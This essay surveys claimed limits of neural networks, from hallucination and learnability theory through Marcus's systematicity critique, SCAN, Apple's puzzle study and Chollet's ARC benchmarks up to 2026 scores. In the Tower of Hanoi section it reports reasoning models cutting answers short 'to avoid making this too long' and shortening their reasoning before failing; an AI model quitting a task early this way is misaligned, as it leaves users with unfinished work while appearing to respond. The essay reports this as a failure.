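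The result does depend on *calibration*, meaning roughly that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training produces calibration. Suppose we multiply the probability of every output the model rates above a certain threshold by a factor *s*, then rescale all the probabilities to total 1. The rate at which the loss changes as *s* moves away from 1 is called δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in *s* would reduce the loss. Training that has reached a local minimum should therefore leave δ close to zero, as long as the network can make such a simple adjustment. A model that never makes errors must have a large δ, so it can't be a good minimum of the ordinary training loss.

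That loss governs only the first stage of training, which produces a *base model*. Developers then train the model further, often with reinforcement learning, and it no longer has to match the frequencies in the text. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this second stage and less so afterwards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* states that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, use a calculator for arithmetic, and say "I don't know" to everything else.

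Such a system escapes the diagonal argument only because abstaining no longer counts as an error. In the table above, "I don't know" would be wrong in every column. Most people would say that someone who admits ignorance isn't making anything up, so the later definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models go on guessing after the second stage because of how developers score them. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Developers can change this incentive by penalising wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses three points, a model that is right with probability *p* averages *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points by answering, which is positive only if *p* is above 75 per cent.

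There is still a limit that applies to all future models, and it resembles Shannon's. No model can reliably state a birthday that appears nowhere in its data, whatever its architecture. Developers can choose whether it guesses or abstains, and they can let it search for the answer, but searching works by giving it more information. This limit is narrower than the title *Hallucination is Inevitable* suggests.

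### A learning problem that the axioms cannot settle

For one large class of problems, theorists do have a general measure of how much data learning requires. Suppose a learner has to find a yes-or-no rule from a known family. The *VC dimension* of the family, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "*x* is above this threshold", it is 1, because such rules can label a single number either way but can't label the smaller of two numbers yes and the larger one no. For parities over 50 bits, it is 50. A family is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples required grows with the dimension. Like Shannon's capacity, the measure applies to every method. It ignores computing time, however, so gradient descent can fail to learn a hidden parity even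 when few examples are needed.

In 2019, Shai Ben-David, Pavel Hrubeš, Shay Moran, Amir Shpilka and Amir Yehudayoff proved that no similar measure exists for learning in general. They found a learning problem for which the existence of a learner can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics.

The motivating example is a website that has to show the advertisement whose target audience visits most often, without knowing in advance who will visit. In the abstract version, the visitors are numbers between 0 and 1. An unknown distribution gives all the probability to finitely many of them. The learner sees a sample and must name a finite set of numbers that captures at least two thirds of the probability.

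Ben-David and his co-authors show that this is possible only if samples can be compressed in a certain way. In this kind of compression, Alice has a few numbers and sends some of them, but not all, to Bob, who must then name a finite set that includes every number Alice had. This is easy with whole numbers. If Alice has 3, 8 and 20, she sends 20, and Bob names every whole number from 0 to 20. The same method fails for numbers between 0 and 1. If Alice sends 0.5 as her largest number, Bob would have to name infinitely many numbers to include everything below it.

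Alice and Bob can succeed if the *continuum hypothesis* is true. It says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. In that case, one can arrange the numbers between 0 and 1 in an unusual order, in which the predecessors of any number can be written as a list (first, second, third and so on). Alice takes three numbers and sends the one that comes last in this order. She then looks up the other two in its list of predecessors and also sends whichever is further down. Bob names both numbers and everything above the second one in the list. This set is finite and includes the number Alice kept back.

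Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen proved that the standard axioms cannot settle the continuum hypothesis. In some mathematical universes that obey the axioms, Alice and Bob have a strategy, so the problem is learnable. In others, there are so many real numbers that no such strategy works, so the problem is not learnable.

This is far from any learning that a computer does. A computer stores numbers with finite precision, and a standard 32-bit format has fewer than 4.3 billion of them, so the learner can name them all. Even if inputs can be strings of any finite length, the learner can number the strings and use the strategy for whole numbers. Ben-David and his co-authors trace the undecidability to a definition that asks whether a learning *function* exists, not whether an algorithm does. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, proves that Alice and Bob have no strategy if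 Bob's rule must be Borel measurable, a mild condition that rules out functions nobody could describe explicitly. His proof holds whether or not the continuum hypothesis is true, so the problem is no longer undecidable under that condition.

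## The prediction that networks cannot generalise to new combinations

When several rules fit what people have seen, they tend to favour one that applies to every case. Someone who learns the invented verb "to dax" immediately understands "dax twice" without having heard the phrase before. Since the 1980s, several critics have predicted that neural networks will not generalise like this. They expected networks to handle their training examples and similar ones, but to fail on new combinations of familiar parts. Researchers can test this prediction on each new kind of network, and have done so for decades.

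### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematic thought

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property *systematicity*. A system that builds thoughts out of symbols, much as we build sentences out of words, has it automatically, because both thoughts use the same parts and the same rule. A neural network need not have it, since one could build a network that can represent the first thought but not the second.

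Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a neural network at the level of thoughts, though the brain might use one to implement a system of symbols. This conclusion does not limit what networks can compute. They accepted that networks can compute virtually any mapping from inputs to outputs, but argued that being a network doesn't explain why thought is systematic. A systematic network would not have refuted them if it could be interpreted as implementing a system of symbols.

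They also said in a footnote that nobody had used the mathematics of networks to work out what such machines cannot do. Gary Marcus tried to do this ten years later.

### Copying binary numbers

*Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) describes inputs as lists of features, each on or off. The *training space* consists of every input whose feature values all occurred somewhere in training. Suppose a network trains on 0100 and 0010. The input 0110 is new but lies inside the training space, because each of its bits had the same value in at least one training example. The input 0111 lies outside, because the last bit was never 1 in training. Marcus predicted that the popular networks of the time could generalise inside this space, at least sometimes, but never outside it.

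His main example was the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. He built a network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs, and trained it to copy binary numbers. When he trained it on all 1,024 possible inputs, it learned them easily. When he trained it on only even numbers, which end in 0, it failed on the odd ones. Given ten ones, it returned nine ones and a zero. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or the number of layers made no difference.

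As in the four-bit version described earlier, the weights leading out of the last input never change. The effect on the last output unit is easiest to see without a hidden layer. The right answer for this unit is 0 on every training example, so training pushes its weighted sum down, say to −5. The network's S-shaped function turns −5 into an output of 0.007. When the last input is finally 1, it adds its weight, which is still at its random starting value, say 0.3. This raises the sum to −4.7 and the output to 0.009, but the sum would have to be well above zero to copy the 1.

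The other nine output units have learned to copy their bits, but this doesn't help the tenth. The update to a weight leading into an output unit depends on that unit's error, not on the right answers for the other outputs. Copying ten bits is therefore ten separate learning problems. A hidden layer lets the output units share some features, but each still has to learn how to use them from the right answers for its own bit.

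The rules "copy the number" and "copy the number but end with 0" fit the even numbers equally well, so Marcus didn't claim that the network had reasoned badly. He was interested in the fact that people choose the first rule while the network learns the second.

To test whether the network had failed because it lacked experience with the last bit, Marcus first trained a network to copy all the numbers, including odd ones. He then trained it to reverse strings, again using only even numbers, and it still could not reverse the odd ones. People, by contrast, turn S O C into C O S after seeing W X H become H X W and H K X become X K H, and they can do the same with shapes that aren't letters.

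Recurrent networks failed in a similar way. Marcus gave one a separate unit for each word and trained it on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". When given "a blicket is a", it did not predict "blicket". Training on 999 words would not have helped with the thousandth, because the unit for that word would still have its starting weights.

### Networks that escape the argument

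Some networks can copy odd numbers after being trained only on even ones. One design slides a single input and a single output along the string, so the same connection copies every bit. Another represents the whole number as the activity of one unit and passes it on with a weight of 1. Marcus accepted that both work but thought they implemented symbol manipulation, since the first amounts to a program that copies the next bit until none are left.

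His position therefore combines two claims. The first is that networks which train every weight separately cannot learn to extend such a rule beyond the training space. This is a limit on what they can learn, and its cause is known. He stressed that the networks could represent the rule if someone set the weights. The second claim is that any network which does extend the rule must be using symbols. This is much harder to test, for the same reasons as in his later dispute with Bengio over definitions.

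In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) wrote that he was not against neural networks as such. He thought that the popular ones were a small part of a vast space of possible networks, and that good models of the mind probably lay elsewhere in that space. Defenders of the language claim say much the same about the programs nobody has tried, but Marcus gave a reason for avoiding one particular part of the space.

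Most networks now in use fall at least partly outside the scope of Marcus's argument. Convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks apply the same weights at many positions, so what they learn at one position carries over to others. A language model still stores a separate list of numbers for each token, however. If a token never occurred in training, its list would be untrained, and the argument would apply to it.

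This rarely matters for new words, because developers cut text into pieces called tokens, almost all of which occur many times in training. "Blicket" is then a new sequence of familiar tokens. Marcus had considered building words from shared features, but gave two reasons why this would not work in general. Some new items would have features that never occurred in training, and a network that had to predict several possible words at once would blend their features. Language models largely avoid both problems, because a fixed set of tokens can spell any text and the model writes only one token at a time.

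### The ten concerns of 2018

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, applied his old argument to the networks that had since become famous. This was the critique that drew the replies from Dietterich and LeCun. It lists ten concerns, some of which are easier to test than others:

| Concern about deep learning | What one could measure |
|---|---|
| It needs a great deal of data | Examples required to learn a new concept |
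| It transfers poorly to changed situations | Performance after a small change to the task |
| It has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure | Accuracy on sentences with new nesting |
| It struggles with open-ended inference | Accuracy when the answer isn't stated in the text |
| It is not transparent enough | How well people can explain its outputs |
| It makes little use of prior knowledge | Depends on what designers build in |
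| It cannot inherently tell causation from correlation | Predictions about the effects of interventions |
| It presumes a stable world | Accuracy after conditions change |
| Its answers cannot be fully trusted | Errors on inputs designed to fool it |
| It is difficult to engineer with | Cost and reliability of finished systems |

The complaints about transparency, prior knowledge and engineering mainly concern how people build and use networks. The others concern what networks can learn, though only a few include a definite test. Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", so they describe the networks of 2018 and don't set a permanent limit.

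Marcus cited experiments by Robin Jia and Percy Liang to support several of his concerns, including the one about trust. Jia and Liang tested 16 networks that answered questions about a paragraph. When they inserted a distracting sentence into each paragraph, average accuracy fell from 75 to 36 per cent. Marcus argued that this and many of the other problems extended the failure he had found with binary numbers, which makes generalisation the most important concern to follow.

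Some of his claims now look wrong. He defined a "schmister" as a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, and wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning such a concept from a verbal definition. Anyone can now test this by giving a language model a similar definition and asking which members of a family it fits. He also thought deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. His published examples may now be in the training data, but a sceptic can easily invent new ones.

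Marcus called deep learning one tool among many. He wanted researchers to keep using it but supplement it, especially with symbolic systems that handle inference and abstraction.

### Learning to jump twice

One of his main pieces of evidence was a then-recent paper, *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017). It introduced SCAN, a small artificial language of commands that a network translates into sequences of actions. "Jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump, and "jump thrice" becomes three jumps. The language has 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 possible commands.

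Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested 180 variants of recurrent networks, including LSTMs, with and without attention. They trained each variant five times. What mattered most was which commands they held back for the test:

| Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80 per cent | The remaining 20 per cent | 99.8% |
| All that require up to 22 actions | All that require 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
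| "Turn left" alone, plus all commands without it | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, plus all commands without it | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

The first result shows that the networks did not merely memorise, since the test commands were all new. Even when trained on 4 per cent of the commands, one network got about 93 per cent of the rest right.

The large gap between "turn left" and "jump" arose because the networks had practised the two actions differently. Turning left also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the networks had produced it in many contexts. They had produced a jump only in response to the single word "jump". Lake and Baroni compared the vectors that a network computed for different commands, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. "Run" scored 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk", but the closest command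 to "jump" scored only 0.15. The network had not grouped jumping with the other actions, so what it had learned about "run twice" did not carry over to jumping.

Accuracy rose gradually as more combined "jump" commands were added to training. With 8 of them, accuracy on the others was 38 per cent, and with 32 it was 88 per cent. A learner with the rule "do *x* twice" wouldn't need any. Lake and Baroni conceded that their results could be seen as trivial confirmation that training and test data should come from the same distribution, but they pointed out that people cope with differences between the two when they have learned the rule.

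The same weakness appeared in translation. They trained a network on English and French sentences, including 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" with its translation, and then tested "daxy" in eight other constructions. The network translated only one correctly. It got all eight right for "tired", which it had seen in many constructions.

Later studies qualified these findings without overturning them. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found that SCAN did not always test the generalisation it was meant to test. When they reversed the task, so that networks had to recover commands from actions, models that did well in one direction did not necessarily do well in the other. Convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones on SCAN, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), their errors were unsystematic, so they had not fully mastered any of the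 rules. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes recurrent networks as generalising by fuzzy similarity, as Fodor and Marcus had conjectured.

### Practice with changing words

In their first paper, Lake and Baroni suggested training a network on many small learning problems governed by similar rules as a remedy. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried this with a standard transformer, changing the training but not the architecture.

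Suppose that in one problem "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green circle and "fep" means "three times". The network receives a few examples, including "dax fep" with three red circles, and has to answer "wif fep". In the next problem the same words mean something else, so storing the meaning of "dax" in the weights is useless. To do well across thousands of such problems, the network has to work out the meanings from each problem's examples and combine them. This is a form of meta-learning, like the earlier program that learned a good learning rate through training.

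The network did about as well as people who took the same test. James Devitt reports in a New York University press release that both did better than ChatGPT and GPT-4, though Baroni acknowledged that such models had improved. On SCAN, the method brought the error rate on new combinations of "jump" below 1 per cent. Lake and Baroni presented this as a successful answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

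This result rebuts the claim that standard networks cannot achieve human-like systematicity. It is less clear whether the result meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an explanation of systematicity, because the network became systematic only after training that rewarded it. Their defenders can still ask why human minds are systematic without such training, although children arguably get plenty of practice with new words.

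The network also did not learn to extend rules without limit. It failed SCAN's test with longer action sequences, and Lake and Baroni acknowledged that the method does not automatically cover kinds of generalisation the network has not practised. In Marcus's terms, the new training enlarged the training space. Every word had appeared in so many roles that using it in another one no longer required extrapolation, but producing an answer longer than any in training still did.

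### The Tower of Hanoi and other long puzzles

Long answers caused trouble again two years later, in much larger models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested *reasoning models*, language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The study used puzzles because models may have seen popular mathematics problems in training. For example, models had done worse on a 2025 mathematics competition than on the 2024 one, although people had done better on the 2025 one.

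There were four puzzles, each of which one can make larger without changing its rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, one moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, two rows of counters have to change places by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, pairs of clients and agents cross in a small boat, and no client may be with another agent unless their own is present.
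- In Blocks World, one rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including an explicit algorithm in the question did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

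In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. The most damaging objection is that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the models got zero for not solving it. Those results should be thrown out, but the objection doesn't affect the smaller puzzles, which have solutions.

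Lawsen's objection about output length is weaker, because most models collapsed before nine disks, where the answer needs only about 5,000 tokens. The limit was 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit, while one for 13 disks takes 82,000 and does not. Lawsen acknowledges these early failures and suggests that the models cut their answers short, citing one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures, but a model that stops early for no good reason has still failed to finish the task.

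The collapse could be this sharp even if a model applied the right rule throughout and slipped at a constant rate, because each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves. With one slip per 1,000 moves, a model would solve seven disks 88 per cent of the time, ten disks 36 per cent and twelve disks less than 2 per cent. A collapse at eight disks would require a rate closer to one in 100. However, slips alone would not explain why the chains of thought got shorter.

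Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen notes that there were too few trials for a reliable estimate. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have been recalling it. Still, the result fits Apple's finding that giving models an explicit algorithm did not help. The models could state the procedure but not carry it out reliably over hundreds of moves.

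The number of moves is also a poor measure of difficulty. Some models made more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but struggled with other puzzles that had much shorter solutions. Lawsen explains that each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas Blocks World requires a search among many possible moves. The Blocks World prompt required the shortest solution, which is NP-hard to find, although any valid solution counted as correct. Another possible explanation is that the Tower of Hanoi is much more common in training data.

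### Where the training space ends

In June 2025, Marcus welcomed the Apple study and connected it to his 1998 argument. In both cases, a system handled small or familiar cases of a rule and failed on others, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same. Marcus's network failed because certain weights had never changed. That explanation does not cover the reasoning models, which apply the same weights to every move and had certainly seen the numbers of the disks before.

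Evidence from 2026 is also mixed. In METR's tests, models completed long software tasks whose combinations of steps no training set could cover completely, so the collapse of 2025 was not a general ceiling on long tasks. However, models can test their code as they go, which the puzzles did not allow. More varied training would not have helped the small transformers in *Ceiling of a Task* that had to answer without a chain of thought, because they had too few layers for the length of their inputs.

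Networks have repeatedly done worse on tests that went beyond their training, including tests that required longer answers in 2017, 2023 and 2025. But they have overcome most of the particular failures that critics chose as examples, either through an architecture that shares its weights or through training that includes the kind of practice they had lacked. The weakness is therefore real, but it is a poor predictor of which tasks networks will remain unable to do.

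Marcus could predict exactly which numbers his network would get wrong because he knew every training example and how each weight would change. Nobody knows this much about a language model trained on trillions of tokens, so critics cannot say precisely where its training space ends, and defenders often cannot prove that an impressive answer lies outside it.

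## Chollet's 2017 limits and the ARC puzzles

In 2017, François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, argued that deep learning could not do whole classes of tasks, including programming. Neural networks now do much of what he ruled out, and people disagree about whether this is still deep learning. In 2019 he published the ARC puzzles, which test networks without requiring the tester to know everything in their training data. Each puzzle has its own rule, so that nobody could train a network on that rule beforehand.

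### A chain of continuous transformations

In May 2017 Chollet posted two essays on the Keras blog. The first, *The limitations of deep learning*, begins by describing deep learning geometrically. A network turns its input into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space, and each layer moves the points a little. Gradient descent needs derivatives, so the movement has to be continuous. Chollet compares the process to uncrumpling a paper ball, with one small movement for each layer.

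Chollet concluded that reasoning, long-term planning and "algorithmic-like data manipulation" were out of reach for deep learning models, however much data they were trained on. For example, he wrote that even with millions of descriptions of software products and the source code engineers had written for each, nobody could train a model to "simply read a product description and generate the appropriate codebase". He suggested that such failures might occur because no network of practical size can do the task, because training doesn't find the right parameters, or because suitable data doesn't exist.

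Continuity alone rules out very little. Chollet's textbook gives carrying digits in addition as an example of step-by-step logic that suits networks badly. Yet two ReLU units can compute a carry exactly. If *s* is the sum of the digits in one column, then

carry = relu(*s* − 9) − relu(*s* − 10).

For *s* = 9 this gives 0, for *s* = 10 it gives 1 − 0 = 1, and for *s* = 15 it gives 6 − 5 = 1. The function slopes upwards between 9 and 10, but the sum of digits is always a whole number, so the slope doesn't affect the result. A continuous function can compute any discrete rule as long as the possible inputs lie some distance apart.

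Chollet concedes this in the latest edition of the textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, writing that one can embed discrete programs in continuous functions, much as a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of points. Size is not the obstacle either for most tasks that computers do quickly, since networks of moderate size can imitate fast programs.

Chollet's argument is mainly about learnability. He held that a network learns a mapping only where its examples lie close together, and that its answers soon stop making sense elsewhere. He called this *local generalisation*. People can cope with new situations after little or no practice, which he called *extreme generalisation*. A network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, whereas engineers can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts. A network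 that has learned to sort five numbers needs retraining to sort ten, but a few lines of Python can sort a list of any length.

### From a product description to a codebase

Companies now sell systems that write software from a description, but much of the evidence for how well they work comes from the companies themselves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's demonstrations of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, included putting working web applications online directly from prompts. This is close to Chollet's example, but OpenAI chose the demonstrations. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, covering the same launch, lists a score of 57.9 per cent for Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of software development and related work, compared with 37.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra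 and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI compared two later models on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, but those results were also OpenAI's own.

METR's independent measurements show models completing software tasks that take human experts hours. In 2024, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up a non-profit, the ARC Prize Foundation, to run Chollet's puzzles as a competition. The foundation also watched Astra write programs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a maze game with guards and patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added others for combat and the patrols' movements, and one more to check its predictions against what happened. The programs were small, but Astra wrote them without being told the rules of the game.

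Chollet also listed applying the scientific method among the things deep learning could not reach. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which reports the company's own evaluations, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of scientific research workflows. Ranking first doesn't show that a model can do everything a scientist does, but the benchmark would be pointless if no model could do any of the work.

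Nobody seems to have tried Chollet's experiment as he described it, with descriptions and source code as the only training data. Today's models are trained on far more varied text and on problems with checkable answers, and they run their code to find mistakes. Chollet may still be right that pairs of descriptions and programs would not be enough. But his broader claim, that deep learning cannot program however much data one uses, can be true only if today's systems don't count as deep learning.

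### The networks of 2017 or the whole paradigm

The first essay can be read in two ways, because Chollet limits his claim to "current deep learning techniques" in one sentence but refers to "deep learning models" without qualification in another.

The companion essay, *The future of deep learning*, helps decide between them. Chollet described a recurrent network as a geometric transformation inside a loop that a programmer has fixed in advance. He imagined networks that could also use branches, variables, sorting operations and long-term storage as needed. These systems would combine networks, for intuition and pattern recognition, with pieces of ordinary program for reasoning, and would build up a library of reusable parts. Most of these systems would not be differentiable as a whole, so backpropagation could not be the only way to train them. He called all this completely speculative.

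Chollet thought that a continuous function fitted to examples could not learn to program, however many layers it had, but he did not claim that machines could never learn to do so. His claim covers more than the architectures of 2017. But he defined deep learning more narrowly than LeCun did eight months later. LeCun's definition included some of what Chollet proposed as a way to move beyond deep learning, such as loops and branches.

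In the textbook, Chollet adopts the broad reading. He writes that the problems he raised in 2017 are "inherent to curve fitting, the paradigm of deep learning" and that models four or five orders of magnitude larger have made no progress on them. He describes a language model as a database of small programs, learned in training and fixed afterwards. In his account, a prompt can retrieve one program or blend several, but the model cannot assemble a new one to handle something unfamiliar. As evidence, he cites language models' accuracy of only about 70 per cent at adding large numbers when they cannot run code.

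### A puzzle with its own rule

Chollet's puzzles test for this inability directly. He thinks that skill at a fixed task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can increase that skill by adding data or hand-written rules. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into the ability to handle new situations. Two equally skilled systems can therefore differ in intelligence if one needed a thousand times as much practice.

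The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each shows a few input grids with their outputs, followed by a new input. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the output, and gets three tries in the original version. Here is an invented puzzle with two examples instead of the usual three or four. The letters stand for red, blue and grey squares.

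```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
. R .     . . .      B . .     . . .      B . R     ?
. . .  →  . . .      . . .  →  B . .      . . .  →
. . .     . . .      G . .     G . .      . . G
. . .     . R .      . . .     . . .      . . .
```

Most people will see the red and blue squares as falling until they land on the floor or on a grey block. In the test, blue therefore drops to the bottom row and red stops just above the grey square. A rule that moves red squares down three rows and blue squares down one fits both examples equally well, but it gives a different answer, which few people would consider.

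Storing the solutions to other puzzles doesn't help, because the next one has a different rule. Knowledge of language or history doesn't help either. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only what he calls Core Knowledge, the basic understanding of the world that he assumes people are born with. That should give all test-takers, human or machine, roughly the same starting point.

Practice can still help indirectly. Vakde points out in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. A system trained on fifty puzzles with falling objects will solve the fifty-first more easily, even if its exact rule is new. Chollet qualifies his claim that one cannot practise for the test with "at least in theory".

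### Five years of low scores, then o3

People find these puzzles easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and between them solved every task. Language models did badly. Chollet writes that between 2019 and 2025 developers scaled up base models, which answer without extended reasoning, by a factor of about 50,000, while their scores rose from 0 to around 10 per cent.

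In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a reasoning model that scored 76 per cent on the ARC puzzles at about $200 per task and 88 per cent at more than $20,000 per task. Spending a hundred times as much halved the failure rate, from 24 to 12 per cent. Chollet, who had not expected this from scaling alone, called o3 the first model to show signs of genuine fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with novelty. He added that the result felt more like cracking a code with a supercomputer than nimble reasoning.

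ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles need longer chains of reasoning and are harder to solve by trying every possibility. At least two members of the public solved each task, and people took about five minutes on average. Base models again scored roughly 0 per cent. In the textbook, Chollet concluded that solving these puzzles would require "something beyond current TTA techniques". TTA, or test-time adaptation, is his term for reasoning or learning during the test.

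The foundation's 2025 competition ran until 3 November and strictly limited entrants' computing power. Nobody won the grand prize. ARC Prize reports that 1,455 teams took part and that the best score on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 was 24 per cent, at $0.20 per task.

The first prize for a paper went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for *Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks*. Her network has about seven million parameters, far fewer than a language model has. It proposes an answer and then applies the same layers repeatedly to improve it. Vakde reports that a small ordinary transformer matched the score of such recursive networks on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. By his own measurement, it reached 44 per cent after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card, which cost 67 cents. It reached only 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

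By the summer of 2026, large models had nearly solved both versions of the ARC puzzles. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 and 90.4 per cent on them in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | Base language models | 0% to about 10% | About 0% | No extended reasoning |
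| December 2024 | o3 preview | 76% | Not yet released | About $200 per task |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 88% | Not yet released | Over $20,000 per task |
| April 2025 | o3 as released, medium effort | 53% | Under 3% | ARC-AGI-1 score from semi-private tasks |
| November 2025 | Competition winner | – | 24% | $0.20 per task, private tasks |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | Slightly dearer than earlier top scorers |

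The version of o3 that OpenAI released scored much lower on the ARC puzzles than the preview version, so the preview's scores reflect the computing power used as well as the model.

### What the successful systems added

Every leading entry in the 2024 competition adapted during the test in some way. One method is *test-time training*, which means continuing gradient descent on the puzzle being solved. The falling-squares puzzle has only two examples, which are too few to train on, but one can make more by changing the colours of the squares and mirroring the grids. With the eight colours that ARC offers besides black and grey, this turns the two examples into 24. The network then takes gradient steps on these examples before it answers the test. Its parameters are no longer frozen, so Chollet's description of a static database doesn't apply.

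The method relies on some human help, because whoever recolours and mirrors the grids assumes that colour and left-right direction don't matter to the rule. Vakde's transformer also starts from random weights at test time. It trains on the training puzzles and the example grids of the evaluation puzzles, while the answers stay hidden.

Models like o3 rely instead on reinforcement learning, which trains them to write better chains of thought. If a model makes eight attempts at a problem and only one ends in the right answer, a simple scheme gives that attempt a reward of 1 and the others 0, then subtracts the average of 1/8. This leaves 7/8 for the successful chain and −1/8 for each failed one. A gradient step then makes every token of the successful chain more probable and every token of the failed chains less so, in proportion to these numbers. The program that checks the answers doesn't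 have to be differentiable. In 2017 Chollet had named reinforcement learning as one way to train systems that are not differentiable as a whole, though the network inside this kind of system still learns by gradient descent.

The other addition is *program search*. The rule of the invented puzzle fits into three lines:

```
for each red or blue square, lowest first:
    while the cell below it is empty:
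        move it down one row
```

A computer can test such a program on the examples and discard it if any output is wrong. Finding the right program among so many is difficult, as it is with assembly code. Chollet proposes letting a network suggest which programs are worth trying, as an experienced programmer considers only a few approaches. A language model can do this by writing code. ARC Prize gave its first prize for the 2026 contest to Tufa Labs, whose small open model plays games by writing Python, running it, looking at the result and writing more.

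### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched on 25 March 2026, replaces the grids with small games. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to discover both by acting. At launch, the foundation reported that people had solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 per cent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a best score of 0.37 per cent, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports 0.50 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.6.

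The scoring makes these numbers look worse than they are. For each level, a player earns

(human actions ÷ player's actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. A model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 earns 1 per cent for the level, even though it finished. One that needs twice as many actions as a person earns 25 per cent. The score is therefore not the share of games solved.

Scores stayed low for a few months and then rose quickly. These are results with the foundation's own test software, before Astra:

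| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |

The May figures come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and are for games that the foundation keeps semi-private. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the figures for Opus 4.8 and Sol. In July, Alberto remarked that someone who simply extrapolated the trend would expect models to solve ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year.

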